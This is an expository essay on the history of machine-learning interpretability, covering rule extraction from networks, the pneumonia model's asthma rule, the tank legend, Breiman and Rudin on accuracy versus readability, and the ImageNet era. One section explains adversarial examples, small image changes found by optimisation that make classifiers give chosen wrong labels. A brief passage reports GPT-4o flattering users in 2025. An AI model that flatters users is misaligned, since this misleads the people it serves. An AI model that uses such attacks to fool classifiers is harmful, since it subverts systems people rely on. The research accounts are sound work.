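Fidelity is different from accuracy. If a network classifies 90 percent of yes-or-no cases correctly and a tree agrees with it on 95 percent of them, the tree's accuracy may be anywhere from 85 to 95 percent. A tree loses fidelity when it corrects one of the network's mistakes.

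Craven and Shavlik reported trees with high fidelity that were still small enough to read. In general, a tree has to grow to match a network more closely. To see how quickly, suppose a network has five on-or-off inputs, with 32 possible combinations, and answers yes when at least three inputs are on.

| Tree | Number of tests | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Tests one input and repeats its value | 1 | 22 of 32 (69%) |
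| Takes a majority of the first three inputs | 5 | 26 of 32 (81%) |
| Tests inputs until the answer is certain | 19 | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| Uses the single test "at least 3 of these 5" | 1 | 32 of 32 (100%) |

A rule that checks whether at least six of eleven inputs are on takes one line, but an exact tree that tests one input at a time needs 923 tests. TREPAN therefore allowed tests that count inputs. These help only when the network's weights are roughly equal, so they can't briefly summarize a network like NETtalk, whose units combine many unequal weights.

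The 19-test tree also shows a weakness in fidelity as a measure. It agrees with the network on every possible input, but it checks the input values one after another, whereas the network adds them all at once. A tree can therefore have perfect fidelity and still give a false account of how the network reached its answer, which is a failure of faithfulness. Researchers can also rarely check every input. NETtalk's seven-letter window has about 17 billion possible contents, most of them nonsense, so a tree could match it on every word in the dictionary and still differ on a new surname.

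Researchers have kept working on the problem. *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors* (Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues, 2025), a review that first appeared in a journal in 2024, classified 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained models. It also covered 117 methods for building such knowledge into models, as Towell and Shavlik had done at the start of their procedure. The researchers checked whether anyone had released working software for each method.

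Developers still face a choice between models that predict well and models that people can interpret, and Ciatto and colleagues present extraction as a way around it. They consider decision trees unusually easy to understand, but warn that even trees become harder to interpret as the data they describe becomes more complex.

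## A pneumonia model that was accurate but not trusted

In the 1990s a team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon had to choose between a model that predicted well and one that doctors could read. The team included Bruce Buchanan, who had helped build MYCIN. They wanted to know which pneumonia patients could safely stay at home, where treatment costs far less than in a hospital.

### Eight ways to predict a death

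*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Each patient's data included 46 findings from around the time of admission, such as age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. About 11 percent of the patients died. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

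The neural network had eight hidden units and about 600 weights, and took a day to train. The methods compared with it included a rule learner and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted findings and converts the total into a probability. Another method looked up the 400 most similar past patients and counted how many had died.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had found with the rule learner on the same patients that accuracy was a poor guide to a model's usefulness. When they counted every mistake equally, the learned rules classified about 90 percent of the test patients correctly by calling nearly everyone low-risk, including 422 of the 451 who died. The researchers then counted a missed death as 30 times worse than a false alarm. The new rules called 1,521 patients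 low-risk, and 15 of those died. That death rate met the doctors' target of about 1 percent, although the rules now classified only about 45 percent of all the test patients correctly.

Cooper and his team therefore asked how many patients died among those a model had picked as likely survivors. When each model picked about 30 percent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 percent of those picked died. The team varied the share picked from 10 to 60 percent, and at every share the death rates for the eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The neural network, logistic regression or a method that blended several logistic regressions had the lowest rate each time. The team calculated that a future study would need between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients to find a statistically significant difference between logistic regression and any one of the other models.

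The network's lead looked larger on a second set of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. In *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005) measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who did badly than to one who did well. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Their best network scored 0.863 and logistic regression scored 0.774. But learned rules scored 0.851 and a simple probability model 0.854, neither significantly worse than the network. Logistic regression had scored 0.828 when trained on fewer patients, and the researchers suspected that the way they chose its variables had caused the drop.

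### The asthma rule

The rule learner produced rules that people could read. They looked like MYCIN's, although a program had found them. One rule classed patients under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood as low risk. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports another, which predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. Rich Caruana had worked on the project's neural networks at Carnegie Mellon and was at Microsoft Research when he described the rule. The papers of 1995 and 1997 list asthma among the findings but don't mention the rule.

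Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average, which made asthma seem to lower the risk in the records. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 percent of asthmatic patients would die at home and 5 percent would die in intensive care. If they all go to intensive care, the records show only the 5 percent death rate, and a model trained on those records will rank asthmatic patients among the safest. If a hospital then sent them home based on the model's predictions, their death rate would rise from 5 to 20 percent.

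The rule correctly predicted outcomes for patients who received the usual care, but it was dangerous as advice about who needed that care. The team's records covered only hospital patients, so they had to assume that anyone with a very low risk of dying in the hospital would also have a very low risk at home. They had stated this assumption in 1997, and the asthma rule violates it. They could have avoided the assumption by randomly assigning patients to home or hospital, but they considered that unethical.

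Caruana and his colleagues reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the neural network certainly had too. They knew several ways to fix this fault, such as retraining the network without the asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use the network on patients because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. For example, doctors might also treat pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, and a network might then learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had made the same mistake about asthma, but a person could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to positive.

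The researchers could have checked the network for the asthma fault by switching that input on and off and watching the predicted risk. This works for faults that are already suspected. Searching for unsuspected ones takes much longer, because the 46 inputs form 1,035 pairs, and a network can also respond to combinations of three or more.

Holding back a better model can also hurt patients and waste money. In 2005 Cooper and colleagues, including Caruana, estimated that following their best network's advice would cut admissions from 59 to 43 percent of patients and save about $1.5 billion a year across American emergency departments. They called the estimate preliminary. It relied on the old assumption about home treatment, because 132 of the 394 patients the network would have sent home had been hospitalized.

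### A model made of graphs

For the 2015 paper, Caruana and his colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate contribution from each finding. Theirs also included contributions from some pairs of findings:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, so the left side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each xⱼ is a finding, such as temperature, and fⱼ is a curve that converts it into points to add or subtract. In logistic regression every fⱼ is a straight line, so the risk can only rise or fall steadily as the temperature goes up. The additive model can learn that both a low temperature and a high fever are dangerous. Each fᵢⱼ converts a pair of findings into points, and people can view it as a colored map.

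The formula is close to the one Samuel used for checkers, but with curves instead of fixed weights. The computer learned the curves by combining many small decision trees that each used a single finding. It then searched the 1,035 pairs of findings and kept the ten that best explained the remaining errors. The complete model therefore consisted of 46 graphs and ten maps.

A doctor can work out a prediction by hand. With an average death rate of about 10 percent, β₀ is about −2.2. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If the patient's other findings add nothing, the total is at least −0.85, or a risk of at least about 30 percent. This arithmetic is a faithful explanation of the prediction because it is the calculation the model performs.

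Caruana and colleagues compared the model with several others. They also tried it on a much larger task, predicting which patients would be readmitted to the hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUCs.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (each corrects the ones before) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
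| Additive model, single findings only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Their results don't include a neural network, but they say the networks of the 1990s scored about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on the pneumonia data. That would make the additive model about as accurate as the network the team had rejected.

The asthma pattern turned up again in one of the graphs. Two others linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk of death, probably because these patients also got earlier or more aggressive treatment. Nobody on the original project had noticed these two patterns. They are the best evidence that the team was right to worry about unknown faults, although Caruana and his colleagues wanted further investigation before calling them errors.

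The graphs also exposed oddities in the data. The heart rate graph was flat from 40 to 120 beats a minute because the database recorded every normal rate as zero and so showed no patients in that range. The age graph showed risk jumping at 67 and again at 86. The researchers wondered whether retirement had changed people's insurance and whether doctors treated the very old differently, but they could not rule out chance.

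An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert has to choose how much to raise it, because the records include too few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care to estimate the amount. Removing asthma from the data and retraining is riskier, because the curves for related findings, such as wheezing, could change to compensate, and the error might remain where it is harder to notice.

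Readability also depended on a model's size. The readmission model had more than 4,000 terms, too many for anyone to study, so the researchers instead listed the terms that mattered most for one patient at a time. This can explain a single prediction, but an error like the asthma rule could go unnoticed if nobody looks at the graph for that term.

In *Transparent ML*, a talk to other researchers, Caruana (2017) described an imaginary hospital model that was trained on data from a million patients and had an AUC of 0.95. He said it would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

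### The network that was supposed to find tanks

A more famous story about a network that learned the wrong thing is probably untrue. In the usual version, the US Army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on photographs the researchers had set aside for testing, then fails on new ones. Somebody notices that all the pictures with tanks were taken in one kind of weather and all those without in another. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an online essay, collects dozens of versions, which differ in nearly every detail.

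| Year of telling | Supposed task | What the network supposedly learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Find tanks in a wood | Sunny pictures had tanks |
| 1998 | Find tanks behind trees | Cloudy pictures had tanks |
| 2001 | Find tanks against varied backgrounds | The time of day |
| 2002 | Tell friendly from enemy tanks in the Gulf War | Publicity photos were sharper than spy photos |
| 2011 | Find camouflaged tanks in a forest | One roll of film came out darker |
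| 2017 | Tell American from Russian tanks | American tanks stood in sunshine |

The 1992 version comes from Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a "legend" in an article. Hubert Dreyfus left the word out when he retold the story in a book that year. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman also looked for the story's source. He considered a well-known set of military photographs but ruled it out because the Dreyfus article was older.

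In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall of the company Philco-Ford did real research on recognizing tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, and he mentioned no embarrassing failure. The group was also interested in removing differences in overall brightness, which would have made it hard for a classifier to learn the weather.

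The computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered a likely origin for the rest. He remembered attending a talk in Los Angeles, about fifty years earlier, on a network that detected tanks. From the audience, he suggested that the network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. If his memory is right, people who later retold the story turned his suggestion into a result. Classified reports could still describe a real failure, but nobody has produced one.

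The asthma rule changed a decision about patients, and Caruana used it as an example to argue for models that experts can edit. The tank story reached a far larger audience through textbooks, lectures, a BBC documentary and, in 2017, *The New York Times*. A computer architecture textbook by Linda Null and Julia Lobur used it to support the claim that nobody can understand how a network with more than 10 to 20 neurons reaches its results. But Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already learned a fair amount about a network with 80 hidden units, and in the tank story itself, people look at the photographs and work out what the network learned.

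The real case is also a better argument for readable models than the tank story. In the story, more testing exposes the network's fault. Testing the pneumonia network on more hospital records would have made it look better, because those records would have contained the same pattern. The fault would have appeared only after doctors followed the network's advice and sent asthmatic patients home.

### Whether accuracy costs understanding

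The pneumonia team gave up a little accuracy to get a model they could interpret. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had spent 13 years as a consultant before returning to academia, argued in *Statistical Modeling* (2001) that statisticians had made this sacrifice far too often. He divided his profession into two cultures. The first, which by his estimate included about 98 percent of statisticians, assumes that a simple formula with some random noise produced the data, and draws conclusions from that formula. The second treats the process that produced the data as unknown, and judges a model by how well it predicts cases it has not seen.

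Breiman objected that conclusions drawn from a readable formula are about the formula itself. However clear they are, they may be wrong about nature if the formula imitates it poorly. Many different models also often fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a formula. Many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1 percent of the best one, yet a researcher would draw a different conclusion from each about which variables matter. Breiman found the same effect in neural networks when he trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

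Breiman's experience shows how persuasive a readable model can be. He once explained a decision tree about delays in criminal trials to a group of Colorado judges. One branch singled out District N as slow, and afterward he heard a judge say, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet." But Breiman also found that removing 2 or 3 percent of the data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error, and that tree might not have included District N.

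He gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave random forests, which he had helped develop, an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because nobody can easily follow the votes of 100 trees. He advised people to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand why the model worked.

That advice suits forecasting better than deciding on treatment. In *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, Judea Pearl (2020) recalls first thinking that Breiman was trying to separate models that describe data from models of what causes the data, and being unhappy with the emphasis on prediction. The asthma rule passed Breiman's test because it held up on patients the learner had not seen. Correcting the rule required both being able to read it and knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

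Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, rejected the idea that people usually have to choose between an accurate model and a readable one. In a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, she argued against using opaque models for high-stakes decisions and then explaining them with a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matched the original in every case, the original would be unnecessary. If it doesn't, it is wrong about some cases, and the person affected can't tell whether theirs is one of them. She wanted people to use a readable model wherever it predicts as well as an opaque one.

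In an August 2026 interview with Scallan (*On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, 2026), Rudin traced her view to a project on New York's power grid, where an opaque model had recommended repairs that made no sense. When she switched to simple models, the engineers could see what was wrong with the models and the data. After they fixed both, the simple models were more accurate than the opaque ones had ever been.

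Rudin now has mathematical support for her position. For loans, criminal risk and many health problems, she said, the data are too noisy to justify a complicated model. Two patients with identical findings may have different outcomes, so every model makes some mistakes, and chance obscures any difference in accuracy between complicated and simple models. She and her collaborators have proved that under very general conditions, this kind of noise lets simple models perform as well as complicated ones. In the pneumonia study, for example, the team would have needed tens of thousands of patients, and in some comparisons millions, to tell its models apart.

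She is also more hopeful about the Rashomon effect than Breiman was. She calls all the models that fit a dataset about equally well its Rashomon set. The larger the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model, or one that meets some further requirement, such as fairness. Researchers can also check which variables matter in every good model and which matter only in some. This partly answers Breiman's worry about relying on one model's explanation of the data, though a hospital that picks a single readable model without examining the others still runs that risk.

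The evidence from tables of named measurements mostly favors Rudin. The additive model beat random forests on both of Caruana's tasks and came within 0.0002 of boosted trees on readmission. A fair test would compare the opaque model with the best readable one available. Breiman's comparisons are weaker evidence against her because they use a single tree grown by the usual method, which is just one kind of readable model and often not the most accurate. On a breast cancer dataset with nine variables, a forest made half as many errors as a single tree (2.9 percent against 5.9). On a diabetes dataset with eight variables, the gap was only about one percentage point.

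On images, though, a simple model can be much less accurate than a complicated one. One of Breiman's datasets consisted of handwritten digits, each a grid of 256 gray dots. A single tree got 17.1 percent of them wrong, a forest 6.2 percent, and a neural network designed for the task 5.1 percent. An additive model of the digits would have 256 graphs, each relating the darkness of one dot to the chance that the digit was, say, an 8. Anyone could read the graphs, but they would explain very little, because a dot means nothing without its neighbors. The labels also contain little noise, since people nearly always agree on what a digit is, so a complicated model can keep improving long after a simple one has stopped. In 2001 Breiman already knew of a system of more than 1,000 trees that got only 0.7 percent of digits wrong, close to the human limit.

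Rudin's group has built image classifiers that explain a label by showing similar patches from training pictures. This makes part of the decision visible, but an ordinary deep network still determines which patches count as similar. Language presents the same difficulty, because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. Nobody has built a fully readable model that translates or answers questions as well as a large neural network.

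## The 2012 ImageNet result and the case for accepting opacity

When Arthur Samuel wrote his checkers program in the 1950s, the readable method was also the one that won games. By 2012 this was no longer true in image recognition. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue) describes the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Other computer vision researchers switched to similar networks over the next year or two. They then had to decide how much it mattered that they didn't understand their best systems, and some of the field's most prominent people argued that it mattered very little.

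### What the winning network replaced

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs, sorted by workers hired online into about 22,000 categories. The contest used 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million images for training and 150,000 for testing. A program had five guesses for each test image, and it made an error if none was correct. The entry from Krizhevsky's team at the University of Toronto had an error rate of 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. It averaged the outputs of seven networks, two of which had trained on extra images, but a single network trained without them still had an error rate of only about 18.2 percent.

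The runner-up used features that people had designed. Its program measured how sharply brightness changed in different directions within many small patches of each image. It then summarized how the patches differed from typical ones and trained classifiers on the summaries. A researcher could say what each brightness measurement represented because somebody had chosen it.

The Toronto network started from the red, green and blue values of the pixels and learned its own features by backpropagation, so none of them came with a name. Its first layer had 96 kernels, each a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colors. The network slid each kernel across the image, multiplying weights by pixel values and adding up the results, so a kernel responded wherever its pattern occurred. People can still read this layer, because the kernels show stripes at various angles and blobs of color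 when printed as small pictures. The second layer is harder to read, because each of its kernels has 1,200 weights (5 × 5 × 48) that apply to the outputs of the first layer instead of to pixels. Near the end of the network, almost 17 million weights connect two layers of 4,096 hidden units. The whole network had 60 million adjustable numbers, about 3,200 times as many as NETtalk.

The runner-up wasn't transparent as a whole either. It also averaged several classifiers with large numbers of learned weights, so explaining why it had labeled a photograph "leopard" would have meant adding up a great many small contributions. Vision researchers mainly gave up the named components and the idea that a vision system should express what its designers knew about seeing. That idea had been influential. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Yann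 LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and "therefore provided no insight into how to design a vision system".

Speech researchers had gone through a similar change a generation earlier. In the 1970s many speech programs relied on linguists' rules about sounds and grammar. Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM treated the task as a problem in probability and looked for the words W that were most likely to lie behind a recording A. These are the words that maximize

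P(A|W) × P(W).

The first factor is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that recording, and the second is the probability that anyone would say them. The computer estimated both probabilities from recordings and text. Jelinek joked, in a line that survives in several versions, that his system got better every time he fired a linguist. But his statistical systems still had parts with names, such as words and the sounds that make them up.

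Later language systems did without those as well. Wright (2026) quotes a 2018 lecture in which Hinton said that a system with "no linguistic knowledge whatsoever" works much better. Hinton then corrected himself, saying that the system has a lot of linguistic knowledge but "it wasn't put in by people".

### Themes in random mixtures

To find out what a network had learned, researchers often took one hidden unit at a time, found the images that activated it most, and looked for something the images had in common. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tested this method in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit all had a straight diagonal stroke, and those for another had a rounded stroke at the bottom. When the researchers combined the units in random proportions, the images that most activated the combination also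 shared a feature, such as a loop at the lower left. The Toronto network gave similar results with photographs.

A theme in the images that activate a unit most is weak evidence that the network uses that unit to represent the theme, because the top images for a random mixture of units would have had a theme too. Szegedy and his colleagues concluded that the information is in the pattern of activity across a whole layer, which is much the same conclusion Sejnowski and Rosenberg had reached about NETtalk. The new evidence was informal, since the researchers judged the images by eye, and people can find a theme in almost any ten pictures. But this tendency is also a reason to distrust the themes people had been finding in single units.

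### Whether good results are enough

One argument for accepting opacity is that good results on data the system hasn't seen are all the evidence anyone needs. Breiman recommended judging models this way in 2001, and the ImageNet contest scored entries only on such results.

Quartz's *The case against understanding why AI makes decisions* reports a version of this argument by David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. He argued that machine learning models work because they use more variables than a person can follow, so making them simple enough to explain would defeat their purpose. He wanted the public to decide what a system should optimize for, such as speed or safety in a self-driving car, and to regulate that instead of the system's inner workings.

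The pneumonia network is a problem for both of them. Its makers wanted it to predict deaths and optimized it for exactly that, and tests on new patients' records could not expose the asthma fault.

A second problem is that tests can miss rare failures. If a system has probability p of failing in a particular way on each test, its chance of getting through n independent tests without that failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n. A program that gets through all 150,000 ImageNet test images without a certain kind of mistake could therefore still make that mistake about once in every 50,000 images. The organizers of NIPS's 2017 symposium *Interpretable Machine Learning* had this sort of risk in mind when they wrote that people need ways to understand the "rare but costly mistakes" of self-driving cars.

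Szegedy and his colleagues found a third problem, which surprised people more. They took an image that a network classified correctly and had a computer search for the smallest change, r, that would make the network give a chosen wrong label:

minimize ‖r‖ such that f(x + r) = the wrong label.

Here x is the list of pixel values, f(x) is the network's label for it, and ‖r‖ is the size of the change. The search succeeded for every image they tried, on every network. Changes that people could hardly see, averaging less than 1 percent of the brightness range, made the Toronto network label a whole set of randomly chosen photographs "ostrich". They called the altered images adversarial examples.

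Small, deliberate changes to handwritten digits caused more errors than much larger random noise. A network got none of the digits right after the deliberate changes, but it still got 51 percent right when the researchers added random noise about sixteen times as large, which left the digits barely readable to people.

The changes also worked on networks they had not been designed for. In the experiment below, networks A and B learned from the same 30,000 digits but had different numbers of hidden units, and network C learned from 30,000 other digits. The figures are error rates on test images.

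| Change to the images | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Smallest changes that fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same changes, enlarged | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of the enlarged size | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

All three networks were about 98 percent accurate by the usual measure. Szegedy's team suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, even though one lies close to nearly every ordinary image. The team compared these examples to the rational numbers, which take up no length on the number line although every point has rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

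The same paper contains evidence against blaming opacity for all this, because the researchers also fooled simple classifiers with no hidden units, whose weights anyone can print and inspect. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that the cause was simple addition. Suppose a unit adds up 150,528 inputs, as many as the Toronto network received, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. Randomly raising or lowering each input by 0.01 typically moves the total by about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. If each change instead has the same sign as its weight, nothing cancels, and the total rises by about 15.

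This explanation assumes that a deep network behaves like a single weighted sum near an image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption by finding exactly where a network switches from one weighted sum to another. The network switched more often between an image and its adversarial version than it did in a random direction. So six years after the discovery, researchers still disagreed about why the failure happened, even though they had full access to these networks and could produce it whenever they liked.

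### Hinton's handwritten 2

Hinton told people who worried about opaque systems in medicine that doctors are opaque too. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, he scrawls a 2 on a piece of paper and asks what makes it a 2. Whatever feature people name, he says, he can show them a 2 that lacks it. He thinks radiologists similarly can't fully explain how they read a scan.

The psychological evidence usually cited for this is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued that people mostly explain their own judgments by picking a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing what happened in their minds. These explanations are right when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

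Much of their evidence came from experiments that others had published. In one, people with a fear of snakes looked at slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up for slides that warned of an electric shock but not for slides of snakes. Afterward, these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did who knew the sounds were meaningless, but they didn't report being less afraid. In another experiment, people changed their opinions after being made to write essays against their own views. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and had no sense of having changed it.

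In the most famous case, an experiment with stockings, passersby judged the quality of items laid out in a row and strongly favored the one on the far right. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides, no one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when asked.

*A Recipe to Save Lives* needs only a weaker claim than this. Nisbett and Wilson took it as already established that people have almost no awareness of how they perceive things, and wrote that it would be absurd to ask someone how they do it. Recognizing the digit 2 is perception. Their own, more controversial claim was about judgment and choice, and a doctor's decision about whether to send a pneumonia patient home involves a good deal of both.

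In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, one of the makers of Logic Theorist, disputed the controversial claim. They argued that the inaccurate reports came from asking people about things they had never paid attention to, so those people had to guess instead of remember. People who talk while they work on a problem, as Simon's subjects did, don't have to guess. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking experiment tests the wrong thing. The position of the stockings may have caused the decision without being part of the process of deciding, so a person could miss it and still describe that process accurately.

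Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right, it doesn't follow that an opaque machine is acceptable. Jessica (2021), in *Not being able to say why you see a 2 doesn’t excuse*, quotes a colleague, Keith, who argues that minds may be beyond our understanding, but a prediction model is an abstraction, and people can choose abstractions they understand. Jessica isn't sure she follows him. She points out that a single unit in a network is a simple abstraction, but understanding it tells you little about the whole network.

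Adversarial examples suggest a better reply. A hospital trusts radiologists who can't explain their judgments partly because it has long experience of how radiologists go wrong, and because other people can usually spot the mistake. A network can match a radiologist's error rate and still make mistakes that no radiologist would make and nobody has learned to expect, such as labeling a chest X-ray an ostrich.

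### Aspirin and clinical trials

In December 2017 NIPS, the main conference for neural network research, held a debate on whether machine learning needs interpretability (NIPS, *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana*, 2017). Rich Caruana, who had helped reject the pneumonia network, argued that it does. He used the asthma rule to show that people may find a fault in their testing only if they can read the model. Yann LeCun, by then head of AI research at Facebook, took the other side. He accepted that people have to test carefully, but pointed out that patients took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. He has kept to this view. *AI in Healthcare*, a post by the medical software company Nabla, quotes him as saying that the answer lies in testing and clinical trials "more than explainability".

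LeCun's comparison with drugs is only partly fair. An unexplained drug is acceptable because researchers have tested it in a trial, assigning patients to the treatment at random and tracking the results. A test on old records is much weaker evidence, and the pneumonia team had considered a randomized trial unethical. Other supporters of medical AI didn't want to be held to that standard. David Naylor, the physician who worked with Hinton on his case to doctors, listed the belief that "we need randomized trials for everything" among the obstacles to adoption. He thought most of these systems were closer to diagnostic tests, which need validation but not the same kind of trial, so a hospital that follows his reasoning can't also rely on the comparison with drugs.

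Aspirin's history supports both sides. Studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness, by counting cases, without knowing the mechanism, as LeCun would expect. But by then doctors had been giving aspirin to children for about eighty years.

### The alchemy speech

At the same conference, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley received an award for a paper they had written ten years earlier. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had "become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. He meant that researchers were collecting tricks that worked without knowing why. He accepted this in photo-sharing software but objected to it in systems that affect health care and elections. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the two men explained that they had not meant the word as an insult, since alchemy had produced practical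 results, and that they wanted to start a conversation about the growing gap between success and understanding.

LeCun was insulted anyway. In his posted reply, *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he calls the charge wrong and dangerous. He argues that inventions usually come before the theory, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. He adds that researchers once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks worked, because nobody could prove that training would succeed. He compares their preference for methods they could analyze to looking for lost car keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

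LeCun's history is a good reason not to wait for a theory, but it gives little support for doing without understanding. He didn't use it to argue for that; he called understanding a good thing and told Rahimi to help produce it. The steam engine is also an awkward comparison, because its builders knew what every valve was for even though they lacked thermodynamics. Nobody knew what every hidden unit in the Toronto network was for.

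The two men were arguing mostly about training methods. A complete theory of why backpropagation finds good weights might not help a hospital understand what its own network had learned about asthma. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a blog post about the quarrel, compares machine learning to cryptography before it had a mathematical foundation. That comparison supports LeCun less well than the steam engine does, because the old ciphers also worked well until someone set out to break them, as Szegedy's team had done with image classifiers.

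### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist known for his work on learning from rewards, made a broad case against hand-built knowledge in his short 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". Using examples from chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, he argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps for a while, but that general methods using more computation then outperform those programs. He called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and wanted researchers to build methods that can discover that complexity, instead of building in what people think they have already discovered.

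Krizhevsky and colleagues had drawn a similar lesson in their prologue, writing that with enough data and computation "learning beats programming" for complicated tasks with many noisy cues. Their own network shows that this lesson has limits, because they had built a fair amount of knowledge into it. It applied the same kernel everywhere, which assumes that an object looks alike wherever it appears. They also trained it on mirrored and shifted copies of the photographs, which assumes that a reversed leopard is still a leopard. Without these copies, the network did much worse on new images. Sutton allowed for this, and noted that modern networks keep only a few general assumptions of this kind. By contrast, the methods that lost in 2012 relied on detailed knowledge about which measurements matter.

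Taken strictly, the lesson is about what people build into a system. It leaves open whether they can understand what the system learns, so someone could accept the lesson and still study trained networks. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts makes roughly this reply, using the example of how language models keep track of word order. The original method didn't work for very long texts, and making it bigger would not have helped. Researchers studied what the models had learned and found a method that did scale, with no theory of language built in.

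Potts also answers people who think nobody can understand such networks. He writes that the networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up on those. Many founders of AI expected the same in the 1950s, but people designed only the training procedure, not what the networks learned.

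In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users to an extreme degree. People noticed this from its behavior, and the company fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Potts acknowledges that, as far as he knows, nobody needed to look inside the model, which is a point in favor of those who say that testing is enough.

### Explanations from history and sociology

Historians and sociologists have asked why these arguments persuaded people when they did. In a 2018 article on the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks, Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières explain the outcome largely by institutions. For decades the symbolic camp held most of the prestige and much of the money. Neural network researchers kept working at the margins until large datasets and cheap computing let them win contests that their opponents also had to respect. The three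 sociologists mapped which authors AI papers cite together and interviewed researchers, one of whom described the shock of the 2012 result. The citation maps are good evidence of who belonged to which camp, but they can't show why anyone changed their mind.

The historian Matthew Jones, also writing in 2018, traces the change to the years after the Second World War. He argues that people who analyzed data for the military and for business came to value prediction above a true account of causes, and that academic statistics followed slowly and reluctantly. He draws on their technical papers and their recollections of their work. Breiman fits the pattern well, since he turned against readable formulas after years as a consultant. On Jones's account, the preference for prediction already existed before the 2012 contest, which reinforced it by scoring entries on the accuracy of their predictions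 and giving no credit for being understandable.

Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford (2020) are more suspicious. They use "enchanted determinism" to describe talk that presents deep learning as magical and beyond explanation, yet accurate enough to make decisions about people. They think this talk helps companies avoid responsibility. Their evidence is the language of researchers, companies and journalists, so it shows more about how people describe these systems in public than about why engineers chose them.

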